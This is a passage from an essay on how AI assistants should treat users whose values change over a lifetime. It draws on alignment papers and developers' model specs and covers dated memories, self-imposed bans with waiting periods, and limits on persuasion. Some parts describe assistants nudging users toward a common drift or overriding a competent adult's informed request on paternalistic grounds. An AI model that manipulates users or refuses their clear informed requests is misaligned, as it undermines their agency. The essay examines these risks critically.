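Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target altogether. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment someone asks. They may also have no settled ranking, because they can't weigh one value against another. Nora might be unable to say how many evenings with her ill father she would give up for a year in Lisbon, but a reward function would have to assign a number anyway. And when people rate a chatbot's answer, they usually judge whether it is a good answer of its kind, so their ratings are weak evidence of what is good for them over a lifetime.

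Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes that come from new information from those that don't. If Nora stops wanting a job because she learns that the employer doesn't pay its staff, an assistant can serve the preferences she would have with full information. This doesn't help when a person's selves at different times are equally well informed but want different things. Pettigrew proposes adding up the preferences of these selves, or time-slices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this raises the problem of how to weight the slices and ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

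"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, much as a good doctor or lawyer follows standards that go beyond what the client wants. The people affected would negotiate those standards. The paper accepts that learning and maximising a person's preferences can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

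"Be a good assistant" doesn't settle Nora's case. One reasonable person may think a good assistant sends her abroad because she asked it to, while another may think it should mention her pension first. If the people who negotiate the standards are mostly middle-aged, they may also build in a middle-aged view of what young people should want. However, the proposal has the advantage that a role can include procedures. An assistant could have a duty to point out a conflict between Nora's old and new instructions, even if nobody has decided which should take priority.

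### What developers tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this guidance, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it.

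According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. The revision also covers supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If Nora at 40 asked for a permanent post, a model following these principles would probably treat her request as better evidence of what she wants than her old enthusiasm for Lisbon. If she seemed torn, it would help her think the decision through.

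OpenAI relies on instructions partly because it worries about its own power. In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explained that if models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to an assistant that decides for Nora whether her past, present or future self knows best.

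Tomašev and colleagues quote Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, which says that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement "can adapt to novel situations". A rule such as "always follow the most recent instruction" is easy to check, but it would treat Nora's change of mind after a year's thought the same way as a message she sent at two in the morning. A model that uses judgement could tell the two apart, but outsiders would find its behaviour harder to predict, and its developer's opinions could more easily affect the result. OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

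Neither approach shows how models behave in practice. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new rules about memory, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version resembles the old one in philosophy and practice, and that the answers to many of its new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. Conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves are among the hard cases.

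A developer's published values could also change the people who use its AI models. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model so that a developer's fixed values influence every assistant's picture of its user. The assistants then draw all users towards the same point, even if those users never meet. Developers who want to respect how people change would have to check for this common drift across millions of users, because the drift in any one person could be too small to see.

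### Design choices and their costs

Developers can make some improvements without deciding which self's preferences should take priority. The simplest is to date every memory. "Nora likes short contracts abroad" is much less useful than "In March 2026, aged 28, Nora asked for short contracts abroad because she wanted to see the world before settling down." The date shows how old the evidence is, and the reason shows that she expected her preference to change. The assistant should also record whether she stated a preference or it inferred one from her purchases.

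Detailed records carry a privacy risk, since anyone who knows what Nora has feared and hoped for over twelve years also knows how to persuade her. She should be able to delete them, although deletion would make slow changes harder to detect. Old records can also hold her back. An assistant that often reminds her how adventurous she used to be is the kind Tomašev and colleagues warn about. The assistant could show her old answers only when she asks for them or is about to make a decision that is hard to reverse.

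An assistant could ask Nora about her priorities after a birth, a divorce, a move abroad or the loss of a job. It should not assume it knows the answer, because life events explain only a little of how much people's values change. Passing feelings are strongest in the weeks after a shock, so the assistant should treat what she says then as provisional and ask again some months later. Because many changes have no obvious trigger, it should also ask at regular intervals, and more often when she is young.

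People will tire of these questions, and their wording can affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people were more willing to choose a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. "Do you still want adventure?" and "Are you ready for more security?" might likewise get different answers from the same person on the same day. Varying the wording would help, as would asking the person to choose between goals instead of rating each one.

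**Self-binding.** Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Obeying her would make the original request useless, but refusing for ever would take away her control over her own diet.

A waiting period is a compromise between preventing lapses and respecting real changes of mind. Suppose the assistant lifts the ban only if Alice asks on three days, each a week apart. Suppose also that a passing craving makes her ask on 20% of days, and that cravings a week apart are unrelated. After any first request, the chance that cravings alone will produce the other two is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. She would begin about 27 such attempts a year, so cravings alone would lift the ban roughly once a year. If she had really changed her mind, she would wait two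 weeks. A longer period would stop more lapses but frustrate her more when she was serious.

Bans of this kind should be narrow and expire unless Alice renews them, and she should choose the waiting period herself when she sets one up. A six-month ban on fast food is narrow and temporary, whereas an order never to let her give up her political ideals would put the assistant in the position of the Russian nobleman's wife. Each ban should also allow exceptions for new facts, such as a doctor telling Alice to change her diet.

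**Limits on influence.** Developers could avoid training an assistant to maximise how satisfied its users will be later, since that objective rewards persuasion most directly. They could also limit how much the assistant may change people, and test whether it stays within that limit by randomly giving some users a version that avoids the subject. Detecting a small shift would take thousands of people, and the test would still show only the average effect, because nobody can observe what an individual user such as Nora would have become without her assistant.

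Limits on methods are easier to apply to one person. A developer could forbid false claims, threats, and any technique that would stop working if the user knew about it. These rules would still permit an open argument that changes someone's mind and the slow effect of which jobs an assistant shows. Stricter rules would reduce that effect but could make the assistant less useful. People use an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot mainly to be influenced, and someone who asks for help to stop smoking wants the assistant to change her.

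### The paternalism objection

Many people will object that this is none of the assistant's business, because Nora is a competent adult. If she asks for a contract abroad at 40 and the assistant consults her old answers, predicts her future ones and asks whether she is sure, it has put its own judgement in place of hers. It may also be wrong, because it has to rely partly on people's memories and forecasts of their values, which are unreliable. A friend who did this would be tiresome, and a company that did it to millions of people would have a worrying amount of power over how they live.

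The usual reply is that simply doing what Nora asks isn't neutral either, because the assistant has helped shape what she asks for through the jobs it has shown her and the way it described them. If it ignores this influence, the influence continues unexamined, often controlled by a company that profits when she spends more time with its product. Nora also chose some of the safeguards herself, and enforcing a waiting period she chose doesn't overrule her in the way that enforcing one the assistant invented would.

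This reply supports putting dates on memories, disclosing influence, and asking a question before a decision that is hard to undo. It doesn't support refusing a clear and informed request because an earlier Nora would have disliked it or a later Nora might regret it. The assistant could tell her once how a contract abroad would affect her pension, and then help her apply for the contract.

Even a single reminder can influence a decision, and someone has to choose which decisions warrant one. An assistant that mentions pensions whenever Nora looks at work abroad, but never mentions boredom when she looks at office jobs, favors her cautious self. It could ask her which reminders she wants, and ask again every few years. Her answers would depend on her values at the time, so at 28 she might turn off the warnings she would be most grateful for at 60.
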